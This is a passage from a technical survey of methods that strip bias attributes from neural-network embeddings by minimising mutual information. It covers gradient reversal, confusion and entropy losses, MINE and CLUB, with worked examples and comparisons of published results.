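while the predictor minimises L(q). Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, analysed this arrangement for networks of unlimited capacity. For any fixed encoder, the best predictor outputs the true probabilities, so L(q) becomes H(B|Z) and the encoder's objective becomes H(Y|Z) − λ H(B|Z). Adding the constant λ H(B) gives H(Y|Z) + λ I(Z;B), the objective of the previous section. Adversarial training therefore has the same optimum and the same conflict when label and attribute are correlated.

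An ideal predictor also gives the encoder the correct gradient. Small changes to such a predictor do not affect its loss to first order, so the gradient of the bound with the predictor held fixed equals the gradient of the mutual information.

### Gradient reversal

The encoder and the predictor have to move the same loss in opposite directions, while standard training code moves every weight downhill. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a **gradient reversal layer** between the two. On the forward pass, the layer hands the embedding to the predictor unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −λ before passing it to the encoder. With learning rate η, the updates are:

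- predictor weights: subtract η × gradient of L
- label classifier weights: subtract η × gradient of the task loss
- encoder weights: subtract η × (gradient of the task loss − λ × gradient of L)

Ordinary gradient descent then trains all three parts together.

Their problem was domain adaptation, where a network has labelled images from one source and must work on unlabelled images from another. The predictor guesses which source an image came from. In one experiment, they trained on plain MNIST digits and tested on digits blended into patches of colour photographs. Training against the predictor raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled blended images. Adaptation from MNIST to photographs of house numbers failed.

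They raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the gradient from a barely trained predictor is mostly noise. The schedule was 2/(1 + e^(−10t)) − 1, where t is the fraction of training completed, so λ reached 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

The justification came from learning theory and did not mention mutual information. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) bounds the error on the new source by the sum of the error on the old source, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two sources apart, and terms for sample size and for how well any single classifier could do on both. The usual approximation to this measure is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of the best such classifier, and it is zero when that classifier does no better than a coin toss. The mutual-information argument also covers this case, with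 the source of the image as the attribute B, and Xie and colleagues describe domain adaptation as a special case of their method.

Unlike the penalty on a known bias, domain adaptation needs images from the setting where the network will be used, but the only attribute label it needs is where each image came from.

Gradient reversal is still a standard point of comparison. Müller and Berens included it in their 2026 benchmark of medical images. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), found it fast but comparatively weak on the medical task.

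### When the predictor is too weak

Barber and Agakov devised their bound to maximise information, for example when sending a signal over a noisy channel. A lower bound works for maximisation because the true information is at least as high as the bound. In minimisation, however, the bound can fall while the mutual information stays the same. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) make this objection in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. They derive the adversarial loss from the same identity, point out that it gives no upper bound, and attribute part of the method's error to predictors that do not reach the best possible loss.

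A predictor can miss information because it is too simple. The coordinate described earlier is 0 for red images and −1 or +1 for blue ones, so it carries 1 bit about the colour. If the predictor applies only a weighted sum and a logistic function, its best option is to output 50% for every image, which gives a loss of 1 bit and a bound of 0. Its weight on the coordinate is then zero, so no gradient reaches the encoder and training doesn't remove the colour information.

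Bias information that the predictor cannot decode still does harm if the label classifier is powerful enough to decode it. The predictor should therefore be at least as expressive as the classifier that will use the embedding. Ganin and Lempitsky's theory needs a stronger assumption, that the predictor can represent any pattern of disagreement between two label classifiers. They suggest building the predictor from two copies of the label classifier, with a small network on top to compare their outputs.

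Even a sufficiently expressive predictor can be out of date, because each encoder update changes the embeddings it was trained on. Moyer and colleagues suggest training it further between encoder updates. Xie and colleagues considered alternating encoder and predictor updates, which gives more control over their balance, but updated everything at once with gradient reversal because earlier work had found that easier to optimise.

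### A loss above chance

An ideal predictor's loss never exceeds H(B), because it could always ignore the embedding and output each colour's frequency. If the loss rises above H(B), the predictor is wrong about the current embedding, which may still contain information about the colour.

Suppose an embedding coordinate is +1 for red images and −1 for blue ones, and a predictor gives 95% probability to the correct colour. Its loss is 0.07 bits. If the encoder then swaps the signs, the predictor gives the correct colour only 5% on every image, and its loss rises to 4.32 bits. Giving each colour 50% would result in a loss of only 1 bit. However, the coordinate still determines the colour. After a little training, the predictor learns the new signs and its loss drops back, and the encoder can swap them again.

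Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found such circling in a minimal model with one weight each for the encoder, the label classifier and the bias predictor. When they fixed the label classifier's weight at zero, the encoder and predictor weights rotated around the solution without reaching it. They also give an example in which an attribute has three possible values and the first is correct. A predictor that outputs 33%, 17% and 50% has the same loss as one that outputs 33% for each, but only the second output is uninformative.

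They therefore trained the encoder to maximise the *entropy* of the predictor's output, while the predictor still trained on cross-entropy. Swapping the signs in the example above gains nothing under this rule, because the entropy of a 95/5 split is 0.286 bits whichever colour comes first. Only outputs closer to 50/50 raise it. In the minimal model, the weights now converged. In a test on faces under five lighting directions, a newly trained classifier identified the lighting 40% of the time after this training, against 57% after training with the usual adversarial loss. Both methods recognised the person with 89% accuracy. Computing the entropy requires no attribute labels, so the encoder can also train on images without them.

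Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, chose a similar remedy. Their **confusion loss** is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the predictor's output. For n attribute values it is

(1/n) Σ log (1/q(b|z))

where the sum runs over all the values, and it is lowest when the output is uniform. They preferred it to gradient reversal because reversal merely penalises correct guesses. If some attribute values are rarer than others, an uninformed predictor's output is not uniform, so they weighted the losses by the inverse of each class's frequency.

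The difference between the three losses shows up in their gradients. The following table gives the pull of one image on the predictor's log-odds for the true colour, with two colours and losses in nats:

| Probability given to the true colour | Reversed cross-entropy | Entropy | Confusion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | down 0.05 | down 0.14 | down 0.45 |
| 50% | down 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | down 0.95 | up 0.14 | up 0.45 |

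Reversed cross-entropy gives the encoder the largest gradients when the predictor is already wrong, which encourages the encoder to overshoot. The gradients are smallest when the predictor is right and confident, which is when the embedding most needs to change. This weakness comes partly from mutual information itself, because if the red and blue embeddings do not overlap, moving them slightly leaves the colour fully determined. The confusion loss still moves them closer together in that case. Ganin and Lempitsky tried another loss with stronger early gradients, which trains the encoder on swapped source labels, but saw no significant improvement.

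Neither remedy makes up for a poor predictor. With an ideal predictor, the average entropy of the output is exactly H(B|Z). With any other, H(B) minus that entropy may not even be a lower bound on the mutual information. The label-only embedding has 0.714 bits of mutual information, but this estimate would be 0.278 bits with the underconfident 80% predictor and 0.989 bits with the overconfident 99.9% predictor. The logistic predictor that always outputs 50% has the highest possible entropy, even though the embedding determines the colour.

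Alvi and colleagues kept the predictor up to date by training it until its loss stopped falling, and only then taking a step on the task loss plus 0.1 times the confusion loss. They could also remove several attributes at once, using a predictor for each. The attribute labels could come from separate datasets, so faces labelled only for head pose could help remove pose information from an age classifier.

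### *Learning Not to Learn*, step by step

Kim and colleagues combined the entropy term with gradient reversal. They used three networks. The encoder f computes the embedding, g predicts the target label from it, and h is the bias predictor.

Dropping the constant H(B) from the penalty leaves −H(B|Z) to minimise. In place of the unknown P(b|z), they introduce an auxiliary distribution Q(b|z) and minimise

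average of Σ Q(b|z) log Q(b|z), subject to Q = P

The expression is the negative entropy of Q, which is easy to compute because h outputs Q. The constraint is harder to meet, especially early in training, so the method replaces it with a penalty on the divergence between P and Q. It then replaces the divergence with h's cross-entropy against the true attribute labels. The two differ only by H(B|Z), which does not depend on h, so training h on the cross-entropy brings Q closer to P.

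Up to this point, the derivation asks h to lower the cross-entropy and f to raise the entropy. Kim and colleagues then have f raise the cross-entropy as well, on the intuition that the features should make the attribute hard to predict. This extra term is the usual adversarial loss, and so corresponds to the Barber–Agakov bound. The complete objective is

task loss − λ × entropy of h's output − μ × cross-entropy of h

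where f and g minimise the whole expression and h minimises its own cross-entropy. One training step on a batch of coloured digits runs as follows:

1. The encoder f computes the embeddings and g predicts the digits. The task loss updates both.
2. The predictor h outputs colour probabilities for the same embeddings. With h held fixed, f changes to raise the entropy of these outputs, with weight λ.
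3. The colour labels give h's cross-entropy. Its gradient updates h to lower the loss. The reversal layer then flips the gradient's sign, so f changes to raise the loss, with weight μ.

According to Kim and colleagues, f and g first learn to classify by colour. Then h learns to predict the colour from the embedding, which gives f a useful gradient, and f begins to remove the colour information. By the end, h performs poorly because the embedding no longer contains that information. But h could also perform poorly because it is weak or out of date, and a fresh probe is needed to tell which explanation is right.

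The entropy term reduces overshooting but doesn't rule it out. When h gives 5% to the true colour, the entropy term pulls that colour's log-odds up by 0.14λ and the reversed cross-entropy pulls them down by 0.95μ, so the log-odds keep falling unless λ is at least about seven times μ.

### Coloured digits at seven levels of bias

To test the method, Kim and colleagues added biases to public datasets. For the coloured digits described earlier, they drew each image's red, green and blue values from normal distributions centred on its assigned colour. They used a scale from 0 to 1 and redrew any value outside it. They made seven datasets this way, with variances from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005. A smaller variance means a stronger bias.

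Even at the smallest variance, colour does not identify every digit. The mean colours of the ones and the threes are only 0.23 apart, and each value has a standard deviation of 0.14, so a classifier that saw only colour would confuse about a fifth of the ones and threes. Shape therefore helps somewhat in training, although colour alone is enough to classify most digits.

At all seven variances, the full method beat both ordinary training and Kim and colleagues' own implementation of the confusion loss. In most cases, it also slightly beat a network trained and tested on greyscale versions of the images. This is a demanding comparison, because greyscale conversion removes nearly all of the colour and the original digits were grey anyway. When Kim and colleagues tinted all the test images a single colour, the full method's predictions no longer followed the tint.

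### Dark cats and bright dogs

Kim and colleagues then sorted photographs of dogs and cats by the brightness of the fur. One training set, TB1, contained 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats. The other, TB2, contained 6,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats. They left out ambiguous animals such as dalmatians. A network that trained on one set and relied entirely on brightness would get every image in the other wrong. The encoder and label classifier together were a ResNet-18 that had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

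| Training method | Trained on TB1, tested on TB2 | Trained on TB2, tested on TB1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 66.5 |
| Greyscale images | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.6 | 78.1 |
| Confusion loss alone | 85.3 | 78.1 |
| Full method without the reversal layer | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| Confusion loss and gradient reversal | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Full method | 90.3 | 87.3 |

Greyscale conversion helped less here than with the digits because the bias lies in brightness, which remains after conversion. Gradient reversal alone gave more than half of the full method's gain in both directions. Adding it to the confusion loss brought the score within about a point of the full method, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs, so there is little reason to prefer the entropy term to the confusion loss. Combining reversal with a loss that favours uniform outputs seems to matter more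 than which of these losses is used. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) later used gradient reversal with the confusion loss on melanoma images.

Fur colour and species coincide on every training image. This is the limit case in which the objective cannot distinguish the label from the attribute, so the gain must depend on something else. A likely source is the earlier ImageNet training, which had already given the network features for animal shapes. After ordinary training, the network scored 75.0% on the reversed set, where relying only on brightness would have scored zero. The penalty may therefore only have had to change how much the network relied on each of the features it already had.

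### Faces, where age and gender coincide

Alvi and colleagues devised the third test, which uses photographs of actors from the film database IMDb, where the women tend to be younger than the men. The labels were unreliable because a picture on an actor's page may show a co-star, so they discarded images whose labels disagreed with estimates from a commercial face-analysis service, leaving 60,000 of the 150,000 images. They then built two extremely biased training sets. EB1 contained only women up to 30 and men over 40, and EB2 contained only women over 40 and men up to 30.

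On a test set with equal numbers of men and women at each age, the confusion loss raised gender accuracy from 70% to 86% after training on EB1, and from 62% to 82% after training on EB2. In an age classifier trained on the cleaned data with their natural, milder skew, removing gender information lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.9% to 78.1%, and brought the predicted ages of men and women closer together.

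Kim and colleagues repeated the design with their own cleaning procedure and an age limit of 29 for the younger group, which gave 36,004 images in EB1 and 16,800 in EB2. They trained on one set and tested on the other, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Confusion loss | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | EB1 | EB2 | 59.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |
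| Gender | EB2 | EB1 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| Age | EB1 | EB2 | 54.3 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Age | EB2 | EB1 | 48.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 |

The full method improved gender accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 15 to 21 for dogs and cats. An accuracy of 68% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. For age, the confusion loss did slightly better than the full method.

They also used a general test set, a random fifth of the cleaned images, which kept the natural skew. About 68% of its images in these age ranges follow the EB1 pattern, so a network that learned from EB1 to judge gender by age alone would score about 68%. This helps to explain why ordinary training on EB1 already reached 84.4% there, and why the confusion loss added only about one point. Alvi and colleagues reported much larger gains, but their test set was balanced, and their network was pretrained on faces and then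 had its convolutional layers frozen. Pretraining probably matters a great deal when label and attribute always coincide.

Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on faces to the relationship between age and gender. Colour has nothing to do with which digit an image shows, so removing it can only help. They argue that age and gender are not independent, and that removing one may take away features needed to predict the other. They conclude that anyone removing a bias must first understand it well.

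The correlation in the training data cannot be the whole reason, because fur colour and species coincide just as completely in TB1 and TB2. A better explanation is that the same details of skin, hair and face shape may indicate both age and gender, whereas the brightness of an animal's fur has little to do with the shape of its ears.

The bias predictor may also have been too weak. For age and gender, h was a single fully connected layer, whereas for colour it had two convolutional layers. The label classifier g for age and gender had two residual blocks, each with several layers. Any age information that g could decode but h could not would have gone unpenalised. Kim and colleagues did not test a stronger predictor on the faces, so the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from theirs.

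## How do neural estimators such as MINE replace the bias predictor?

A bias predictor takes an embedding and outputs a probability for each value of the attribute. The network in **MINE** (Mutual Information Neural Estimation) takes an embedding and one attribute value, and outputs a score for how well they match. These scores also give a lower bound on I(Z;B). *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) proposed the estimator for both raising and lowering mutual information, and Ragonesi and colleagues turned it into a penalty against a known bias.

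### Scoring true pairs against shuffled pairs

Take a batch of coloured digits and record the embedding z and the colour b of each image. These are the true pairs. Now shuffle the colours within the batch, so that each embedding gets the colour of a random image. Every embedding and every colour is as common as before, but the link between them is gone. Mutual information measures how much the true pairs differ from the shuffled ones. It is the average, over the true pairs, of the logarithm of

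r(z,b) = p(z,b) / (p(z) p(b))

which is a pair's frequency among true pairs divided by its frequency among shuffled pairs. Nobody knows this ratio for a real embedding, so MINE trains a network T(z,b) to approximate its logarithm. The training objective is a bound that the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved:

I(Z;B) ≥ (average of T over true pairs) − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

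The bound holds for any function T for which both averages are finite. If S is the second average, multiplying the frequency of each shuffled pair by e^T/S gives new frequencies that add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution g(z,b). The right-hand side of the bound is the average of log(e^T/S) over the true pairs, and the mutual information is the average of log r over the same pairs. The mutual information minus the right-hand side is therefore the average of log(p(z,b)/g(z,b)), which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence and so never negative. It is zero when e^T/S equals r everywhere. The best score T is therefore log r plus any constant, because the constant cancels between the two averages.

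In the two-colour example, suppose that the embedding records only whether the digit is low or high. True pairs are aligned 95% of the time and shuffled pairs 50% of the time:

| Pair | Share of true pairs | Share of shuffled pairs | Ratio r | Best score, log₂ r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.926 |
| Conflicting | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 | −3.322 |

To get an answer in bits, we use base-2 logarithms and 2^T instead of e^T. With the best scores, the first average is 0.95 × 0.926 − 0.05 × 3.322 = 0.714. The second is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1, and its logarithm is 0, so the bound is 0.714 bits, which is the exact mutual information. An undertrained network might output +1 and −1 instead. The first average is then 0.9 and the second is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the bound is 0.9 − 0.322 = 0.578 bits.

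A bias predictor that gave the usual colour a probability of 80% had the same bound of 0.578 bits. The two agree because we can turn any score network into a bias predictor:

q(b|z) = p(b) e^T(z,b) / S(z), where S(z) = Σ p(b) e^T(z,b)

This predictor's bound is the average of T minus the average of log S(z). The Donsker–Varadhan bound instead subtracts the log of the average of S(z), which is at least as large because the logarithm is concave, so the predictor's bound is at least as tight. Suppose the undertrained network also adds 3 to every score for high digits, whatever the colour. The predictor's probabilities and bound stay the same, but the Donsker–Varadhan bound drops to −0.09 bits.

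When the attribute has only a few values, computing S(z) takes only a few additions, so MINE has no advantage in tightness. It is more useful when the attribute is continuous or has too many values for a predictor to list. Ragonesi and colleagues encoded each digit's colour in 24 bits, eight per colour channel, which allows 16.8 million colours, whereas Kim and colleagues used only eight levels per channel.

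### The training loop

Each step of Ragonesi and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample a batch, compute its embeddings and shuffle a copy of its attribute values. Update the score network to raise the bound. Repeat this K times with new batches.
2. Sample another batch, and compute the task loss and the bound with the score network held fixed.
3. Update the encoder to lower the task loss plus λ times the bound, and update the label classifier to lower the task loss alone.

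The inner loop keeps the estimate up to date as the encoder changes. They used K = 80 for the coloured digits. For the faces, the main text gives K = 40 but the preprint's supplement gives 20. On the most strongly biased digits, they compared K = 20, 40 and 80 and found that more estimator updates made the main network's training more stable. The computation needed for the estimator rises linearly with K. Training on 60,000 digits for 150 epochs in batches of 1,024 takes about 8,800 main network updates and, with K = 80, about 700,000 estimator updates.

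They also clip the penalty's gradient because it can be much larger than the task's, as Belghazi and colleagues did when they used MINE to train image generators. They found that estimation was faster and more stable with discrete attributes, and that plain gradient descent usually trained the estimator better than the Adam optimiser.

Large batches help for a reason that is specific to this bound. The gradient of its second term is

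(average of e^T × gradient of T) / (average of e^T)

with both averages over shuffled pairs. A small batch gives a noisy denominator, and dividing by a noisy number biases the result even when both averages are right in expectation. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the denominator with a moving average over recent batches. When memory was too small for large batches, Ragonesi and colleagues added up gradients over several small ones. This reduces the noise but not the bias, if each small batch uses its own denominator. Their face experiments used batches of only 24 images.

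Finally, they recommend a narrow embedding. For the faces they inserted a 128-number layer before the classifier of a ResNet-50 and penalised that layer, with no loss of accuracy. Later theory supports this choice. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) derives error bounds for MINE that take the finite size of the score network into account. In the form that *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) gives, for sufficiently regular distributions, the error is at most of the order of

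d^(1/2) k^(−1/2) + d^(3/2) (log k)^7 n^(−1/2)

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of neurons in a one-hidden-layer score network and n the number of samples. Halving d cuts the sampling term by 65%. A larger network reduces the approximation error in the first term but increases the sampling error in the second. Müller and Berens went as far as two dimensions for each part of the embedding in their 2026 benchmark, where MINE removed the bias well but took by far the longest to train.

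### Does the estimator compete with the network?

Ragonesi and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid adversarial training. They argue that the estimator is "not competing" with the encoder, which minimises the information that the estimator measures and does not try to fool it. However, their objective is

minimum over encoder and classifier of [task loss + λ × maximum over T of the bound]

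The encoder lowers the same quantity that the score network raises. Adversarial training has the same form, with H(B) − L(q) as the bound. The 2021 workshop version of the paper concedes that this is also a min-max problem and calls the difference subtle.

The encoder can also fool the score network with the sign swap that fooled the 95% bias predictor. Suppose the scores are 0.926 for the matching colour and −3.322 for the other. After the swap, the average score of the true pairs drops to −3.322, while the average of 2^score over the shuffled pairs stays at 1. The bound is then −3.32 bits, although the mutual information is still 1 bit. The bias predictor's loss after the swap gives the same bound.

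Ragonesi and colleagues also argue that a discriminator trained to convergence passes gradients to the encoder that are close to zero almost everywhere, and that MINE avoids this problem because mutual information is unbounded. But for an attribute B with few values, mutual information is bounded by H(B). Once a bias predictor and a score network have both converged, their bounds both equal I(Z;B), so they pass the same gradient to the encoder. That gradient is zero if the red and blue embeddings do not overlap.

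The two methods can agree even before convergence. Suppose red and blue are equally common, and the score network is equivalent to a predictor that assigns 95% probability to the true colour of every image. An image's true pair pushes its score for the true colour down with weight 1, and its shuffled pairs push it up with weight 0.95. The net downward push on the log-odds is 0.05, the same as for reversed cross-entropy.

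In practice, the main difference is how often the estimator is updated. Ragonesi and colleagues update MINE 80 times per encoder update, which keeps its estimate much more current than the single update of gradient reversal does. But a bias predictor can also have extra updates, as it did in Alvi and colleagues' method. Ragonesi and colleagues did not compare MINE with a bias predictor updated equally often, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from MINE itself.

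### Pairing images that share a bias

*Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a later method, in which the estimator compares target features with bias features and does not take the attribute label as input. One small network extracts the target features from the encoder's output, and another extracts the bias features. The paper describes both this method and that of Ragonesi and colleagues as adversarial.

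Its positive pairs can come from two different images. They combine the target features of image i with the bias features of image j whenever the two images have a similar bias. For the coloured digits, this means colours that differ by at most 1 in each channel, and for faces it means the same age label. All other combinations are negative pairs. The estimator M maximises

−log (1 + average of e^(−M) over positive pairs) − log (1 + average of e^M over negative pairs)

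Each training step first updates the encoder and the target branch on the task. It then updates the bias branch ten times to predict the attribute, without changing the encoder, and updates the estimator ten times to increase the expression above. Finally, it updates the encoder to decrease that expression.

According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier methods remove only the link between a red zero's features and its own shade of red, so the features may still correlate with the pinks and roses of other images. This criticism makes little sense for a two-valued attribute, because every red image has the same label and an ordinary estimator already treats them alike. It is more plausible for 24-bit colours. With 60,000 images and 16.8 million possible codes, most of the codes that occur appear only once or a few times, and the estimator has to learn from the data that neighbouring codes look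 alike. Zhu and colleagues build this similarity into the pairs.

Their expression measures dependence but not in bits. If M can take any form, its maximum is −2 ln(1 + c), where c is the overlap between the positive and negative pairs. To find c, we multiply each kind of pair's shares among the positives and the negatives, take the square root and add up the results. Suppose that the bias features record the colour in the two-colour example:

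| Target features record | Overlap c | Maximum of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about colour | 1 | −1.39 |
| The label only | 2√(0.95 × 0.05) = 0.436 | −0.72 |
| The colour | 0 | 0 |

Features that encode only the label still incur a penalty, so removing the bias conflicts with keeping the label, just as it does under the unconditional penalty on I(Z;B). Cross-sample pairs do not resolve this conflict.

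The full method also compares the images' neighbourhoods. Within a batch, it builds two networks of links between images, one based on how similar their target features are and the other on how similar their bias features are. A random walk on each network, with a 50% chance of returning to the start at each step, gives every image a profile of its neighbours. The estimator's score depends on how similar these profiles are as well as on the features themselves. The aim is to stop an image's neighbours from revealing its bias.

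### Accuracy on the coloured digits

Kim and colleagues' coloured digits became the common test for these methods. The following table gives accuracy on randomly coloured test digits, in per cent, at the smallest colour variance (the strongest bias) and the largest:

| Method | Variance 0.02 | Variance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 47.6 | 87.0 |
| Alvi and colleagues (confusion loss) | 67.6 | 91.7 |
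| Kim and colleagues (entropy and gradient reversal) | 81.8 | 95.5 |
| Ragonesi and colleagues (MINE) | 86.4 | 98.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues (cross-sample pairs) | 94.3 | 98.5 |

These figures come from different experiments. Ragonesi and colleagues ran the networks without a penalty and with MINE, but copied the other two results from earlier work. Zhu and colleagues then copied all four rows and ran only their own method. The methods therefore differ in architecture, tuning and colour coding as well as in the penalty. Ragonesi and colleagues also describe the data inconsistently, calling the seven noise levels standard deviations in their text and variances in their table.

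At the smallest variance, Ragonesi and colleagues' three runs had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, more than their 4.6-point lead over Kim and colleagues. At the largest variance, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points and the lead was 2.7. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report a spread. But the gain of nearly 39 points over no penalty at the smallest variance is far too large for chance to explain.

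Comparing Zhu and colleagues' variants with each other is fairer, because the variants share most of their code. At the smallest variance, the variant with separate target and bias features and a standard estimator scored 89.6%. Switching to the cross-sample estimator raised this to 93.3%, and adding the neighbourhood profiles raised it to 94.3%. At the largest variance, the three variants scored 98.0%, 98.3% and 98.5%. Cross-sample pairs therefore seem to help mainly when the bias is strong.

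Ragonesi and colleagues trained on only 2,000 face images so that their networks without a penalty would match the published baselines. With the full training sets, these networks scored significantly higher, which shows how unreliable baseline results copied from earlier papers can be. When they trained on young women and older men and tested on the reverse, MINE raised gender accuracy from 65.0% to 69.1%. With the training and test groups swapped, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 65.1%. Both results are about a point higher than Kim and colleagues', a difference no larger than about the spread between runs. Zhu and colleagues reported 70.4% and 68.1%. Much like Kim and colleagues, Ragonesi and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on faces to the link between age and gender.

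### How much information can the estimators measure?

Belghazi and colleagues claimed that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the proof. The corrected number grows exponentially with the largest score the network can output. They also proved a limit on any method that turns N samples into a lower bound on mutual information that is valid with 99% probability for any distribution. When N is at least 50, the bound will with 96% probability be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, whatever the true value.

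This is because rare events can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose the score network T gives F to all N true pairs and 0 to all N shuffled pairs, so the estimate is F. Shuffled pairs that score F might still occur with probability 1/N, and a sample of N would miss them at least a quarter of the time. Such pairs would raise the true average of e^T to at least e^F/N. A reliable lower bound has to allow for this, so it cannot exceed F − ln(e^F/N) = ln N, which is 10 bits for a batch of 1,024.

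Shuffling can impose the same ceiling directly. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) notes that a random shuffle leaves one item in place on average, so one of the N "shuffled" pairs is still a true pair. In its experiment with batches of 128, the estimates levelled off at log N, which is 7 bits. Shuffles that move every item avoid this ceiling.

The estimates also become very noisy when the true information is high. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, assume that the score network is already perfect. The average of r over the shuffled pairs should then be 1, but with n independent pairs its variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the mutual information in nats. This gives the following minimum standard deviations:

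| Mutual information | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 8 bits | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 bits | 64 | 32 |

With a two-valued attribute, I(Z;B) is at most 1 bit, so neither the ceiling nor the variance is a serious problem. When both colours are equally common, half of the shuffled pairs have the right colour, so there are no rare events to miss and it doesn't matter if shuffling leaves an item in place. The ratio r = p(b|z)/p(b) never exceeds 1/p(b), so the variance is at most (m − 1)/n for an attribute with m values and a batch of n items. For two colours and a batch of 256, the standard deviation is at most about 0.06, which adds less than a tenth of a bit of noise to the estimate.

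The limits can matter when there are more values and the batches are small. Ragonesi and colleagues sorted ages into five-year bins. If the ages filled ten bins, the standard deviation in a batch of 24 faces could be as high as √(9/24) ≈ 0.61.

Mutual information is hardest to estimate for the 24-bit colours. Even at the smallest variance, each colour channel carries about 7 bits, so an embedding that copied the colour exactly would hold roughly 20 bits. A batch of 1,024 is too small to estimate that reliably. But the penalty only has to provide a gradient that points in a useful direction, and Song and Ermon note that an estimate wrong by a constant factor can still work for optimisation. The estimate also becomes more reliable as the encoder removes colour information. Rounding the colours more coarsely would reduce the noise, but the penalty would no longer cover differences between colours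 that round to the same value.

Song and Ermon also tested whether the estimators obey basic rules of mutual information, using handwritten digits and small photographs, each paired with its own top rows. MINE's estimates were correctly close to zero for independent variables. But on the digits, MINE performed poorly on a test of the data-processing inequality, in which adding a processed copy of the data should not change the estimate. Combining two independent image pairs should have doubled the estimate, but with many rows visible it hardly rose for MINE or similar estimators. They conclude that the success of methods that optimise such estimates may have little to do with mutual information. These failures are less worrying for a two-valued attribute, which carries at most one bit of information, because the doubling test failed when the information was high.

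SMILE, a more stable estimator, clips the scores to a range from −τ to τ when it computes the average over shuffled pairs. A smaller τ reduces noise but may bias the estimate. With two equally common colours, r is never above 2, so setting τ to ln 2 or higher would leave the largest correct scores unchanged.

Even for a two-valued attribute, the estimate can be too high or too low. The score network can overfit by memorising each training image's colour. The estimate would then be far too high, as it is with simple counting, and the encoder would receive a meaningless gradient. Training the estimator to convergence at every step, as Ragonesi and colleagues recommend, increases this risk unless the estimate is checked on fresh images. The estimate can also be too low, because a weak or outdated score network can miss information just as a bias predictor can.

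## Can an upper bound or another measure of dependence do the job better?

A bias predictor and MINE both give lower bounds on I(Z;B), so their estimates can fall while I(Z;B) stays the same. An upper bound of 0.1 bits would guarantee that the embedding holds at most 0.1 bits of information about the attribute.

Moyer and colleagues saw a lower bound mislead when they retrained Xie and colleagues' adversarial method. The predictor trained alongside the encoder did badly, which looked like success, but a new predictor trained afterwards recovered the attribute easily. On US census records it identified gender with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the majority. (Xie and colleagues had reported much less leakage, which Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce.)

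### CLUB

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound that uses the same true and shuffled pairs as MINE. If p(b|z) is known, the bound is

CLUB = (average of log p(b|z) over true pairs) − (average of log p(b|z) over shuffled pairs)

Mutual information has the same first term, but subtracts the average of log p(b) instead. The gap between the two is therefore the average, over attribute values b, of

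log p(b) − (average of log p(b|z) over all embeddings z)

Here p(b) is the average of p(b|z) over all embeddings. The logarithm is concave, so the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, and the gap cannot be negative. The gap is zero only if p(b|z) is the same for every z, which means Z and B are independent.

The CLUB upper bound can be loose. In the two-colour example, the usual colour has a probability of 95% given an embedding that records only the label. The average log-probability is −0.286 over true pairs and −2.198 over shuffled ones, so CLUB is 1.91 bits, while the mutual information is 0.714 bits. No embedding can hold more than 1 bit about the colour.

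For a real embedding, nobody knows p(b|z), so Cheng and colleagues train a network q(b|z) to approximate it. The result is no longer always an upper bound. It remains one as long as the pairs that q implies are closer, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the true pairs than to the shuffled ones. For the label-only embedding, different predictors give these values, in bits:

| Probability given to the usual colour | CLUB | Lower bound from the same predictor |
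|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4.48 | 0.50 |
| 95% (ideal) | 1.91 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −1.91 | −3.11 |

Below about 75%, CLUB's estimate drops under the true 0.714 bits. Cheng and colleagues prove that in such cases the error is no larger than the divergence between p(b|z) and q(b|z). For a predictor that has learned nothing, this divergence equals the full mutual information, so the guarantee is no use. CLUB therefore fails in the same situations as the lower bounds, when the predictor is too weak or out of date.

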